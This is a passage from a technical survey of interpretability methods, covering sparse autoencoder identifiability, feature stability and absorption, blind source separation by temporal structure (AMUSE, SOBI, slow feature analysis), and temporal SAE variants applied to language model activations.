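Their positive result appears to need another condition. For example, four factors in two dimensions could point right, left, up and down. Because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, an SAE with components in those four directions reconstructs every activation exactly, but so does one with all four rotated by 45 degrees. This is true no matter how rare the factors are, so reconstruction loss alone cannot distinguish the two dictionaries. A sparsity prior favors the correct one because it uses one component when a single factor is active, while the rotated one uses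 two.

Cui and colleagues' own remedy is to weight some parts of the reconstruction more heavily, using variance as a proxy for how cleanly a part represents one factor. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average automated labeling score over 12 layers from 76.1% to 79.8%. The improvement is not evidence of better factor recovery, because these scores don't depend on decoder directions.

Chen and colleagues require that any other given factor be active on well below 1/√m of the tokens where one factor is active, where m is the number of factors. With 65,536 factors, this limit is about 0.4%. Related concepts in text surely exceed it, and co-occurrence reaches 100% when one concept implies another, as "Paris" implies "city". The limit does seem to matter, since in simulations with 256 factors, where 1/√m is about 6%, the share of factors recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that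 value.

Their result about training is unusual because it covers the steps the algorithm takes, not only the best outcome it could reach. It assumes that the directions are random and that the components learn without affecting one another. For m factors, it requires at least roughly m^1.5 components, or about 17 million for 65,536 factors. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that far fewer are enough when the components interact.

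Zhou and Klindt ask whether a network would preserve sparse factors at all. They consider labels that depend on the factors only through a compressed linear measurement. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the measurement needs, the part of its activation used for classification is linear in the factors and loses no more information than the measurement does. With fewer dimensions, the best activations are generally nonlinear in the factors, so x = As would not hold for the activations an SAE is trained on.

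In their simulations, a sparse solver with supervision recovered the factors almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active factor, and a lower MCC with more active factors. Learning the dictionary was therefore the harder part, even though the activations contained enough information to recover the factors. Their tests on language models compare single neurons across models and so don't test sparse recovery.

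The guarantee from Peng and colleagues is the closest to how people use SAEs, since nobody knows the true number of factors. A dictionary with m directions is guaranteed to recover a factor if that factor's frequency is larger than a constant times the total frequency of all factors beyond the m-th most common. This can cover only a small number of factors. For example, if the i-th most common factor has a frequency proportional to 1/i², a dictionary of 4,096 directions is guaranteed to recover on the order of 64. Recovery was much better in simulations, and Peng and colleagues think a stronger theorem should be possible.

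### Different features from different seeds

The low agreement between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found suggests that some of these conditions don't hold in practice, or that training fails. Nelson and colleagues measured how closely both the directions and the codes agree between runs. They trained pairs of SAEs on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 components and 40 active per token, and matched the directions one to one. In the table, overlap is the number of components active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

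| SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine similarity of directions | Overlap, SAE codes | Overlap, OMP codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

An overlap of 0.398 means about 23 of the 40 active components are the same, even though the matched directions are fairly similar. Nelson and colleagues prove that the active components can differ like this with a perfectly stable dictionary, because some dictionaries allow several equally good codes.

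AbsTopK keeps the 40 values largest in absolute size, so a component can be negative. Ordinary SAEs often use two components with opposite directions where one signed component would do, which gives the dictionary a spark of 2. Allowing negative values raised the overlap to about 31 of 40, the largest improvement in the table. The assumption that all factors are nonnegative therefore seems to cause part of the instability on Pythia.

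The five-step encoder is meant to fix the interference problem, since each step can correct the previous step's code. On synthetic data it worked almost perfectly, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia it had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable components. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to optimisation, meaning that training settles on different solutions in different runs. Alternatively, unlike the synthetic data, Pythia's activations may not consist of 4,096 factors with 40 active at a time, and several dictionaries may approximate them equally well. The theorem guarantees agreement only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, but all four SAEs miss about 15–18% of the activations' squared length.

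Other training methods also affect stability. Chen and colleagues propose Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), which gives groups of components different target activation frequencies and adjusts each component's threshold to meet its target. They compared three seeds on the MLP outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 66,000 components. TopK was the least consistent across seeds. GBA was more consistent and reconstructed about as well as TopK, but the plain L1 penalty was more consistent than GBA in three of four comparisons. The comparisons cover only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of components (about 200 or 33) by peak activation or a related score, so they don't show how consistent the rest are.

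### Units that change with dictionary size

Even a stable dictionary might not contain basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A component for Einstein was approximately a combination of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A sparsity prior encourages such combinations. Suppose the three directions are orthogonal and each has the value 1 on tokens about Einstein. Representing them separately takes three active components and incurs an ℓ1 penalty of 3λ. Representing the combination with one direction takes one active component and incurs a penalty of 1.73λ. If the combination is common enough to justify a place in the dictionary, both TopK and ℓ1 favour it. A dictionary that contains the Einstein direction and its three parts has four linearly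 dependent columns, so the spark condition guarantees unique codes only for k = 1. The γ condition in Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem excludes these dictionaries, but ordinary SAE training does not.

Peng and colleagues found components that were mixtures of simpler ones from a larger SAE, rather than of broader ones as in the Einstein example. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 components on embeddings from two models that represent a whole text as one vector. One component of the 4,096-component SAE was active on mathematical transforms, the *Transformers* films and electrical transformers, and was approximately a sum of separate components from the largest SAE. Peng and colleagues used the largest SAE's components as stand-ins for the true factors, so their decomposition cannot show that those components are basic.

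Their better evidence is that many directions persist across SAE sizes and training texts. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-component SAEs, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched between collections, compared with at most 15% for PCA. Chance matches at 0.7 would be extremely rare in thousands of dimensions. These results are hard to explain if SAE directions are arbitrary, but they may not apply to the token-level activations inside a language model, where most reports of instability come from.

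### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower components in a larger SAE replace a broad component in a small one. In feature absorption, the broad component remains but is no longer active on examples that a narrower component covers. Peng and colleagues' results for words that begin with "a" show both. Each number is the share of words with a given beginning that activated the component.

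| SAE size and component | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, "a" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048, "a" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048, "ab" | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048, "ap" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048, "as" | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Someone who read only the top examples of the second component might label it "begins with a" and not notice that it misses most words beginning with "ab". The "ab" component's direction is roughly 0.85 times a pure "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, so it supplies some of the "a" direction that the second component leaves out on those words.

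The assumption that fails here is that factors are independent, or at least rarely occur together. Call "a" the parent, with value p and direction **a**, and "ab" the child, with value c and direction **b**. The child is active only when the parent is, and for any number t,

p**a** + c**b** = (p − tc)**a** + c(**b** + t**a**)

If p always equals c on the child's examples, setting t = 1 removes the parent's term there, so absorption is sparser by one active component. If the child can be arbitrarily many times stronger than the parent, any positive t would make the parent's value negative on some examples, which a nonnegative SAE can't represent. Negative values of t are still possible, so the child's direction remains ambiguous. Peng and colleagues' theorem for such hierarchies therefore guarantees recovery of when each factor is active, but not of its exact direction.

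Their theory predicts that parents lost at medium sizes return in larger SAEs, and the parent for "a" did return. However, the SAEs with up to 4,096 components had 32 active per text, while the two largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, recovery no longer dipped at medium sizes. The parent seems to have vanished because too few components could be active at once. When absorption appears, it is therefore worth allowing more active components before concluding that the model has no general factor. On labeled hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 components.

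Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem through their definition of an identified dictionary. A dictionary still counts as identified if another dictionary splits one of its directions into several, as long as a positive combination of the pieces restores the original. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know which directions a layer contains, but less useful for someone who wants to edit a concept and must still find all the pieces.

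### Nearly orthogonal dictionaries

Similar directions make codes unstable, so one remedy is to penalise similarity during training. The penalty in Nelson and colleagues' iSAE applies only to components likely to be active together. For each token, it takes the 80 components with the largest values, before only the top 40 are kept, sums each one's squared cosine similarities with the other 79, and averages the sums. On Pythia, the penalty reduced this average from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value of about 0.10 (79/768) expected for random directions in 768 dimensions.

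The seed comparison gave mixed results. The overlap between codes computed by OMP rose from 0.398 to 0.472, as the theory predicts for a better-conditioned dictionary, but the overlap between the SAE's own codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526. On a vision model, the stability of the SAE's codes rose from 0.524 to 0.585. Sparse probing accuracy on Pythia was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four designs, so the changes in stability had almost no effect on it.

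Miller and colleagues added a similar penalty to an SAE with 65,536 components, 20 active at a time, placed after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They froze the decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems. Stronger penalties made the directions more orthogonal without significantly changing accuracy on a standard school mathematics benchmark. In one example, they replaced the component for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman but still got the right answer. They report that edits affect other concepts less as the penalty increases.

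This is a different goal from recovering the factors of an existing network. Gemma changed to fit the new dictionary, so its nearly orthogonal directions are partly a product of the fine-tuning. An unmodified network may represent related concepts with similar directions, as with *cat* and *car* at (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. In that case, a strong orthogonality penalty would push the SAE away from the correct directions.

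## Separating sources by their behaviour over time

ICA and ordinary SAEs ignore token order, so shuffling the rows of a layer's activation table would not change the best solution to either method's objective. Methods that use differences in how factors change over time can identify some factors that ordinary ICA cannot, including Gaussian ones.

### Why order helps with Gaussian factors

The autocorrelation of a factor at lag τ is the correlation between its value on one token and its value τ tokens later. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors each have variance 1. The first changes slowly and has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, while the second changes quickly and has one of 0.2. An analyst has whitened the activations, but the result is still rotated by 45 degrees:

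y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

On any single token, y₁ and y₂ are independent Gaussians, just as s₁ and s₂ are, so a non-Gaussian contrast cannot detect the rotation. Across tokens, however, they are related. The covariance between y₁ on one token and y₂ on the next is (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.35, whereas between s₁ and s₂ it is zero. The full lagged covariance matrix is:

| | y₁ on the next token | y₂ on the next token |
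|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| y₂ | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.2, which are the factors' autocorrelations. Projecting the data onto the eigenvectors undoes the rotation: the first gives (y₁ + y₂)/√2 = s₁, and the second gives s₂.

If both factors had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the matrix would be 0.5 times the identity. Any rotation would leave it unchanged, so it could not be used to find the angle.

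Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion in higher dimensions. In 512 dimensions, a symmetric lagged covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which matches the number of unknowns, since whitening leaves 130,816 numbers undetermined and there are 512 autocorrelations.

### AMUSE

AMUSE, the Algorithm for Multiple Unknown Signals Extraction, applies this idea directly. Tong and colleagues proposed it in 1990. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, set out the assumptions behind it. The mixing matrix is square, invertible and constant over time. The factors are weakly stationary, meaning that their means, variances and autocorrelations do not change, and different factors are uncorrelated at every lag. Their distributions can have any shape, so any number of them can be Gaussian. The algorithm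 has three steps:

1. Centre and whiten the activations to get z.
2. Choose a lag τ, average z(t)z(t + τ)ᵀ over all t, and average the result with its transpose to make it symmetric.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of this matrix and project z onto each one.

AMUSE identifies the factors, up to order and sign, if their autocorrelations at the chosen lag all differ. It has no random starting point, so repeated runs on the same data always give the same components, whether or not they are correct.

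When autocorrelations are nearly equal, small errors in the matrix rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. If the autocorrelations are 0.9 and 0.2, an error of 0.01 in the off-diagonal entry rotates them by 0.8 degrees. If they are 0.51 and 0.50, the same error rotates them by 32 degrees. The tutorial *Blind Source Separation* (2016) states more generally that factors with similar frequency content can be separated in theory, but not reliably in practice.

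This problem could be severe for language models. If the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small held 768 factors with autocorrelations spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring values would be only 0.0013 apart. With a million tokens, the sampling error of each matrix entry would be around 0.001, so AMUSE would mix many factors with similar autocorrelations.

### SOBI

SOBI (Second Order Blind Identification), which Belouchrani and colleagues published in 1997, uses several lags at once. Miettinen and colleagues illustrate the two methods with three artificial series whose equations imply these autocorrelations:

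| Lag | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.99 | 0 |

AMUSE at lag one can isolate the first series but cannot separate the other two. Lag two or three would separate all three series, but an analyst who doesn't know the factors cannot know which lag to choose.

SOBI computes a lagged covariance matrix R₁, R₂, and so on for each lag, and looks for one rotation that makes them all as close to diagonal as possible. It maximises

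Σₖ Σⱼ (uⱼᵀRₖuⱼ)²

where the uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors. Each term is a squared diagonal entry after the rotation. Rotating a matrix does not change the sum of all its squared entries, so larger diagonal entries mean smaller off-diagonal ones. With unlimited data and true assumptions, one rotation makes every matrix exactly diagonal. With real data, the matrices have slightly different eigenvectors, and SOBI finds a compromise.

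The most popular way to find it is to rotate two axes at a time until no rotation improves the result. An algorithm by Miettinen and colleagues instead replaces each u with Σₖ (uᵀRₖu)Rₖu, then makes the vectors perpendicular using the same matrix formula as FastICA. Both algorithms seem to reach the same solution on practical datasets.

SOBI's condition is weaker than AMUSE's, requiring only that for every pair of factors, the autocorrelations differ at one or more of the chosen lags. As *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) explains, SOBI cannot distinguish factors whose autocorrelations match at every lag used. It can still find the subspace these factors span, but the axes within it are arbitrary. A sine wave and a cosine wave of the same frequency are an example, because they have the same autocorrelation at every lag.

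Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *What Is the Relation Between Slow Feature Analysis and Independent Component Analysis?*, expect adding longer lags to improve separation until the autocorrelations have died away. Matrices for lags beyond that point would contain only noise. Whitening errors are another risk for both methods, since no later rotation can correct them. *On the blind source separation of human electroencephalogram by approximate joint diagonalization* (2008) describes alternatives that skip exact whitening. These could be useful for language models, whose extreme activations distort the covariance.

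### Slow feature analysis

Slow feature analysis (SFA) finds quantities that change as little as possible from one moment to the next. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) introduced it in *Slow feature analysis* to learn features that stay the same while the raw input changes, much as an object's identity does when its image moves. Their version first expands the input with nonlinear functions, such as products of pairs of coordinates. For 768-dimensional activations, this would add about 295,000 products, so the linear version is more practical.

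For a component u with mean 0 and variance 1, linear SFA minimises the average squared change:

E[(u(t + 1) − u(t))²] = 2 − 2ρ

where ρ is the lag-one autocorrelation. The fixed variance rules out the trivial answer of a constant. In the example with autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.2, the slow factor scores 0.2, the fast one 1.6 and their 45-degree mixture 0.9, so the slow factor wins. The next component must be uncorrelated with the first and as slow as possible, and so on.

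Minimising 2 − 2ρ maximises ρ, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of the lag-one covariance matrix, in descending order of eigenvalue. Blaschke and colleagues used this argument to prove that linear SFA is equivalent to separation with a single lag of one. Linear SFA therefore returns the same components as AMUSE at that lag, but orders them by slowness, so an analyst can keep only the slowest.

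Slow factors are often hard to tell apart at lag one. Suppose two topics are each present on 21% of tokens, but one lasts 200 tokens at a time on average and the other 210. If each topic has a constant chance of starting and a constant chance of stopping, their autocorrelations are 0.9937 and 0.9940 at lag one, and 0.530 and 0.546 at lag 100, where the gap is about 50 times larger. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) describes a version of SFA with longer lags. Researchers who simulate molecules use this version under the name time-lagged independent component analysis.

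At longer lags, a component can have a high autocorrelation without being slow. Blaschke and colleagues give the example of a signal that alternates between −1 and 1, which changes as fast as possible but has an autocorrelation of 1 at lag two.

### What slowness selects and what non-Gaussianity selects

These methods look for different properties from a non-Gaussian contrast, so they can fail on different factors. Here are four hypothetical factors, assumed to be independent:

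| Factor | Excess kurtosis | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Word A, on 1% of tokens, never twice in a row | 95 | −0.01 |
| Word B, on 1% of tokens, never twice in a row | 95 | −0.01 |
| Topic C, on 21% of tokens, in stretches averaging 200 | about 0 | 0.99 |
| Topic D, on 21% of tokens, in stretches averaging 20 | about 0 | 0.94 |

A kurtosis contrast finds the two words easily but cannot separate the topics from each other. AMUSE and SFA separate the topics but leave the words mixed, because the words have equal autocorrelations. These two methods might not even distinguish the words from noise, because with 768 dimensions and a million tokens, data with no temporal structure would give eigenvalues of up to about 0.04 in absolute value.

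SOBI could separate the words at longer lags if one tended to recur sooner than the other. But many of the components that Liu and Han labeled respond to single words or punctuation marks, and a purely temporal method would probably recover these poorly. It would do better on the topics and genres that tend to rank low on kurtosis.

ICA and linear SFA also learn different filters from images. Blaschke and colleagues report that ICA with a non-Gaussian contrast, applied to natural images, learns filters similar to Gabor wavelets, which respond to edges at a particular position and orientation. Linear SFA on image sequences learns filters similar to principal components, the first of which respond to broad patterns of light and dark. The outputs of both methods can be described as independent, but the methods measure independence differently.

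### Separation by changing variance

Changes in a factor's variance over time can also distinguish it from other factors. Matsuoka and colleagues introduced this approach in 1995, and *Blind source separation by nonstationarity of variance* (Hyvarinen, 2001) describes it as a third way to separate sources, after non-Gaussianity and autocorrelation.

Suppose two independent Gaussian factors have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 in the first half of the data and 0.5 and 1.5 in the second. Over the whole dataset, both have variance 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates have a covariance of 0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second, which average to zero. The overall covariance is therefore still the identity, so the rotation can't be detected from it, but it can be detected from the covariance of either half. If both variances rose and fell together, every rotation would fit equally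 well.

This method needs no correlation between neighbouring tokens, only a division of the data into blocks. The standard version, NSS-JD, whitens the data with the overall covariance and then finds the rotation that makes all the block covariances as close to diagonal as possible. Bachoc, Muehlmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Sample Properties of Non-Stationary Source Separation for Gaussian Signals*, studied a variant that whitens with the average of the block covariances instead. They proved that its estimate converges to the true unmixing matrix, up to order and sign, as the number of blocks grows. Their main conditions are:

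- the factors are independent Gaussian series, and blocks far enough apart are independent
- each factor's mean is constant within a block, and its variance is bounded
- in a fixed share of the blocks, the factors' variances differ from each other, and from zero, by at least some fixed amount

The Gaussian condition simplifies the proof, but the method also works on non-Gaussian data. In simulations with three factors and up to 32,000 time points, the errors matched the theory well.

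In text, each document could serve as a block. A factor for computer code might vary a lot within programming tutorials and hardly at all within novels. But the variant that Bachoc and colleagues studied subtracts each block's mean, which would remove any factor that is constant within every document, such as "this text is in French". Blocks that cross document boundaries would preserve some of that factor's variance.

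Separating factors by their changing variance is closer to using a non-Gaussian contrast than separating them by slowness is. Pooled over both halves, each factor in the example has an excess kurtosis of 0.75, while the 45-degree mixture is exactly Gaussian. Maximizing kurtosis would therefore give the same answer without using the split into halves. As *Double Nonstationarity* (2022) explains, the non-Gaussian model usually treats a factor's values as repeated draws from one distribution, while the changing-variance model treats them as Gaussian draws whose variance differs between intervals. Some methods combine the two models.

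### Learning a separate prior for each factor

The methods above reduce each factor's history to a few averages. Two systems from 2026 instead learn a full probability model of each factor's time course. Both are variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder estimates a distribution over factor values from each observation and a decoder rebuilds the observation from a sample of that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises factor values that are unlikely under a prior. An ordinary VAE uses the same Gaussian prior for every factor, which does not distinguish the true factors from a rotation of them.

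Wei, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AR-Flow VAE*, give each factor a prior of the form

s(t) = a s(t − 1) + σu(t)

where a and σ are learned separately for each factor. With Gaussian u, this would be a standard autoregressive model. In AR-Flow VAE, u(t) is a Gaussian random number that a small recurrent network shifts and rescales according to the earlier random numbers. The factor can then have heavy tails or sudden bursts, and its probability still has an exact formula.

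Wei and colleagues tested the system on linear mixtures of three artificial signals. The recovered signals closely followed the true ones, and the learned values of a grew more different as the match improved. Wei and colleagues call this strong evidence that the priors drive the separation. But different values of a are weak evidence that a separation is correct, because two components that are each 10 degrees away from the true factors in the earlier example would also have clearly different autocorrelations, 0.88 and 0.22.

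Wei (2026), in *SAHMM-VAE*, uses factors that switch between regimes, such as a quiet state and an active one. Each factor has its own hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random with learned probabilities. Wei compares three versions, in which the state determines:

- the mean and variance of a Gaussian
- the parameters of an autoregressive model
- an autoregressive model with flexible, non-Gaussian noise

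All three versions recovered the true signals with correlations very close to 1. They were less accurate at identifying when each signal changed state, though the second version was generally better at this than the first. The third recovered some signals almost perfectly but often estimated their states wrongly, because its flexible noise model could account for changes that were really changes of state. Someone interpreting these states could be misled even if the factors are correct.

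Neither paper compares its system with another method. AMUSE or SOBI might have separated the AR-Flow VAE signals just as well, since the mixing was linear and the signals had different temporal patterns. Both papers leave proofs of identifiability to future work. If the mixing is linear and one-to-one, the older theorems already show that many such factors are identifiable, but they don't guarantee that training a VAE will find them. Those theorems don't hold for the nonlinear decoders that both systems allow, though methods such as time-contrastive learning have guarantees for some nonlinear mixtures. Wei and colleagues also say that AR-Flow VAE needs to become more efficient for longer sequences and more factors. A language model layer would need hundreds or thousands of factors instead of three.

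### What changes in a transformer

Signal-processing methods usually assume measurements at equal intervals, such as every millisecond, but tokens are not evenly spaced. One token may be a comma and the next a long word, and two models may split the same sentence differently, so a factor's autocorrelation depends partly on the tokeniser. This makes "slow" harder to interpret, but it doesn't invalidate AMUSE or SOBI. Their algebra requires only that different factors be uncorrelated across the pairs of tokens being compared, and that the mixing matrix stay the same. An analyst measuring how factors behave within a text should leave out pairs that cross from one document to the next.

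If two factors are independent at every position but both tend to be higher late in a document, subtracting a single overall mean leaves them correlated in the pooled data, and whitening will mix them. Subtracting the mean for each position removes this correlation. Changes in variance matter less, because averaging diagonal covariance matrices gives another diagonal matrix.

The hardest problem is attention, which copies information from earlier tokens. AMUSE and SOBI assume that mixing is instantaneous, but attention can make the activation on token t depend on factor values from earlier tokens as well as current ones. Treating copied information as a separate factor would preserve the equation x = As, but this factor would be correlated with the original at a nonzero lag.

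For example, let s₁ mean "this token is a number" and s₂ mean "the previous token was a number". Suppose numbers occur at random, and scale both factors to mean 0 and variance 1. On any one token the two factors are independent, but s₂ always equals the previous value of s₁. The symmetric lag-one covariance matrix then has zeros on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, even when the data are the unmixed factors. Its eigenvectors are at 45 degrees to the factor axes, so AMUSE would return the sum and the difference of the two factors, regardless of the amount of data.

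Ordinary ICA would not make this mistake, because it only compares values on the same token. Blaschke and colleagues use a random signal and its delayed copy to argue that ordinary ICA misses an obvious dependence. Missing it may be an advantage in a transformer, since "this token" and "the previous token" can affect the next prediction differently.

AMUSE and SOBI also share ICA's limit of one component per dimension, so they cannot recover all the factors of a layer in superposition.

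No published work seems to apply slow feature analysis directly to language model activations, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried SOBI on them. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a related aim, but it trains an SAE to learn a timescale for each feature. A first test of AMUSE on GPT-2 Small would take little compute, since it needs two 768 × 768 covariance matrices per layer, computed from consecutive tokens. Liu and Han sampled token positions at random, so the test would require recording new activations.

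## Temporal priors applied to language model activations

Since late 2025, several groups have added assumptions about time to methods for language models. Most of these methods are modified SAEs, so they can have more components than the layer has dimensions.

### How activations change along a text

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured three properties of activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the Pile, a large collection of documents.

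The first was an effective number of dimensions at each position. They took the activations at the same position in M different texts, scaled each to length 1, and computed

M(M − 1) / Σᵢ≠ⱼ (xᵢᵀxⱼ)²

This measure is about k when the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant when positions were shuffled within each text. The paper concludes that later activations contain more concepts.

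This conclusion doesn't follow directly, because the formula measures variety across texts. If every text had one active factor chosen from 1,000 orthogonal ones, the result would be about 1,000, even though each activation would need only one component. The formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so a direction shared by all activations limits the result. The limit is about 4 if that direction accounts for half of every activation's squared length, and about 6 if it accounts for 40%. The result could therefore rise without any new factors if the shared direction weakened.

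The second measurement was the cosine similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. At a given lag, the similarity changed with position, so the activations aren't stationary, although AMUSE and SOBI assume they are.

For the third, they projected each activation onto the space spanned by the preceding activations. With 500 tokens of context, the projection kept up to 80% of the variance. Because the projection uses the current activation to choose the weights, this result is closer to an upper limit on what a weighted sum of earlier activations could predict than to a forecast. 500 random vectors would capture 22% of the variance of data spread evenly across Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and more if the variance were concentrated in a few directions.

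### Whether an additive loss assumes independence

An ordinary SAE minimises a sum of separate terms, one for each token. If the sparsity penalty R represents a source prior, as it does in sparse coding, the prior for a whole text is

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

where zₜ is the list of component values on token t. This is the formula for independent draws from one distribution. Lubana and colleagues conclude that SAEs assume factors to be uncorrelated over time and equally sparse at every position.

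The algebra is correct, but the first conclusion is too strong. Suppose a component has the value 1 on the first 100 tokens of a text and 0 on the next 100. Its ℓ1 penalty is 100λ, and it would be the same if the 100 active tokens were scattered at random. The objective therefore neither rewards nor penalises persistence. When an activation clearly determines its code, the codes inherit whatever correlations the activations have. Ignoring time is a problem mainly when the code is uncertain and neighbouring tokens could help resolve it.

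The conclusion about sparsity holds for TopK SAEs, but a BatchTopK SAE can use more components on later tokens because it fixes only the average number per token.

Lubana and colleagues also prove that if activations near some point vary in more directions than the number of components the SAE may use at once, an accurate SAE must switch to different components for nearby activations. They suggest that this is a cause of feature splitting. The result applies to any code with a tight sparsity limit, whether or not the data have a time order.

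*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more direct test, using BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. After a component was active, later activations stayed more aligned with its direction than usual. This alignment faded faster in control text made by joining sentences from different documents, which keeps the word order within sentences but removes the continuing subject. These SAEs, which had no temporal prior, had therefore found directions that carry document-level information.

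In a second test, the researchers added weighted component values from an earlier token to the SAE's reconstruction. This reduced the error on new text, but only when the earlier values came from natural documents. Per-token encoding therefore misses some information that the context could supply.

### Splitting activations into predictable and novel parts

Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, processes each token as follows:

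1. A linear map and a ReLU turn the current activation and all earlier ones into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the earlier codes. This is the predictable code.
3. The method decodes the predictable code, subtracts the result from the activation, and gives the remainder to a TopK or BatchTopK encoder, which returns the novel code.
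4. The decoder adds both codes together to rebuild the activation.

Training minimises the reconstruction error, and the sparsity requirement applies only to the novel code. TFA therefore assumes that only the novel codes are independent over time.

"Predictable" is a slightly misleading name, because the attention layer uses the current activation to select which earlier tokens to average. If "zebra" unexpectedly appears a second time, the layer can attend to the first occurrence, and much of the second occurrence's activation may then count as predictable.

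Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On stories, TFA's normalised error was 0.139, compared with 0.152 for BatchTopK. Both had an error of 0.139 on web text, and on code TFA's was slightly higher, at 0.152 compared with 0.149. The comparison gives TFA an advantage because its predictable code can have any number of active entries. According to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, TFA's attention layer also adds about a billion parameters at the dictionary size used there.

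The predictable part makes up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part explains 64–66%. The predictable part may therefore be mostly an offset shared by many tokens, but not entirely, because it still separates events in a story after the mean code is subtracted.

To test this separation, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and label the boundaries. Predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while codes from ordinary SAEs generally had low similarity both within and across events. The researchers also split the activations into slow and fast frequencies and used CKA, a similarity measure, to compare each part with the codes. Predictable codes scored 0.75 with the slow part and 0.18 with the fast part. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they also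 contain some of the slow structure.

Averaging makes any sequence smoother. If codes were independent with mean zero, the averages of the first 50 and the first 51 would have a cosine similarity of 0.99. TFA's smooth paths through stories and conversations are therefore weak evidence. The jumps at event boundaries are stronger evidence, because a plain running average would change gradually there. A running average of ordinary SAE codes would be a fairer baseline than the raw codes.

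Another experiment used sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The similarity between the predictable codes for the subject and the verb was almost the same in these sentences as in unambiguous versions. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the codes reflect the ambiguity, but codes unaffected by it could give the same result.

The best evidence that the model uses the predictable part comes from an intervention. The researchers assigned words to the nodes of a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk through them. The predictable codes formed a recognisable grid, but an average of recent words could form one too, since neighbours on the grid appear close together in the walk. The researchers then used the predictable codes to replace the model's representation of the current node with that of another node. For four of the nine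 nodes, this changed the next-word predictions as the grid implies. Essentially no ordinary SAE allowed such edits.

### A contrastive loss between neighbouring tokens

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an activation combines high-level variables, which stay nearly constant through a text, with low-level variables that change from token to token. Its autoencoder, the T-SAE, reserves 20% of its components for the high-level variables. One loss term trains these components to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and another trains all the components to reconstruct it together.

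A third term makes the high-level components persist. Let zₜⁱ be their values on token t of text i, and let c be cosine similarity. For each text in a batch, the loss includes

−log [exp c(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ⁱ) / Σⱼ exp c(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ʲ)]

and a mirrored term that starts from the earlier token. For two texts, if a token has a similarity of 0.9 with the previous token of its own text and 0.1 with that of the other, the term is 0.37. If the components were constant everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the term would rise to 0.69. The components therefore have to stay similar within a text and differ between texts.

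Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 components, of which an average of 20 were active per token. The T-SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. They explained 94% of the variance on Pythia, compared with 95% for the other two methods, and 75% on Gemma, compared with 75–76%.

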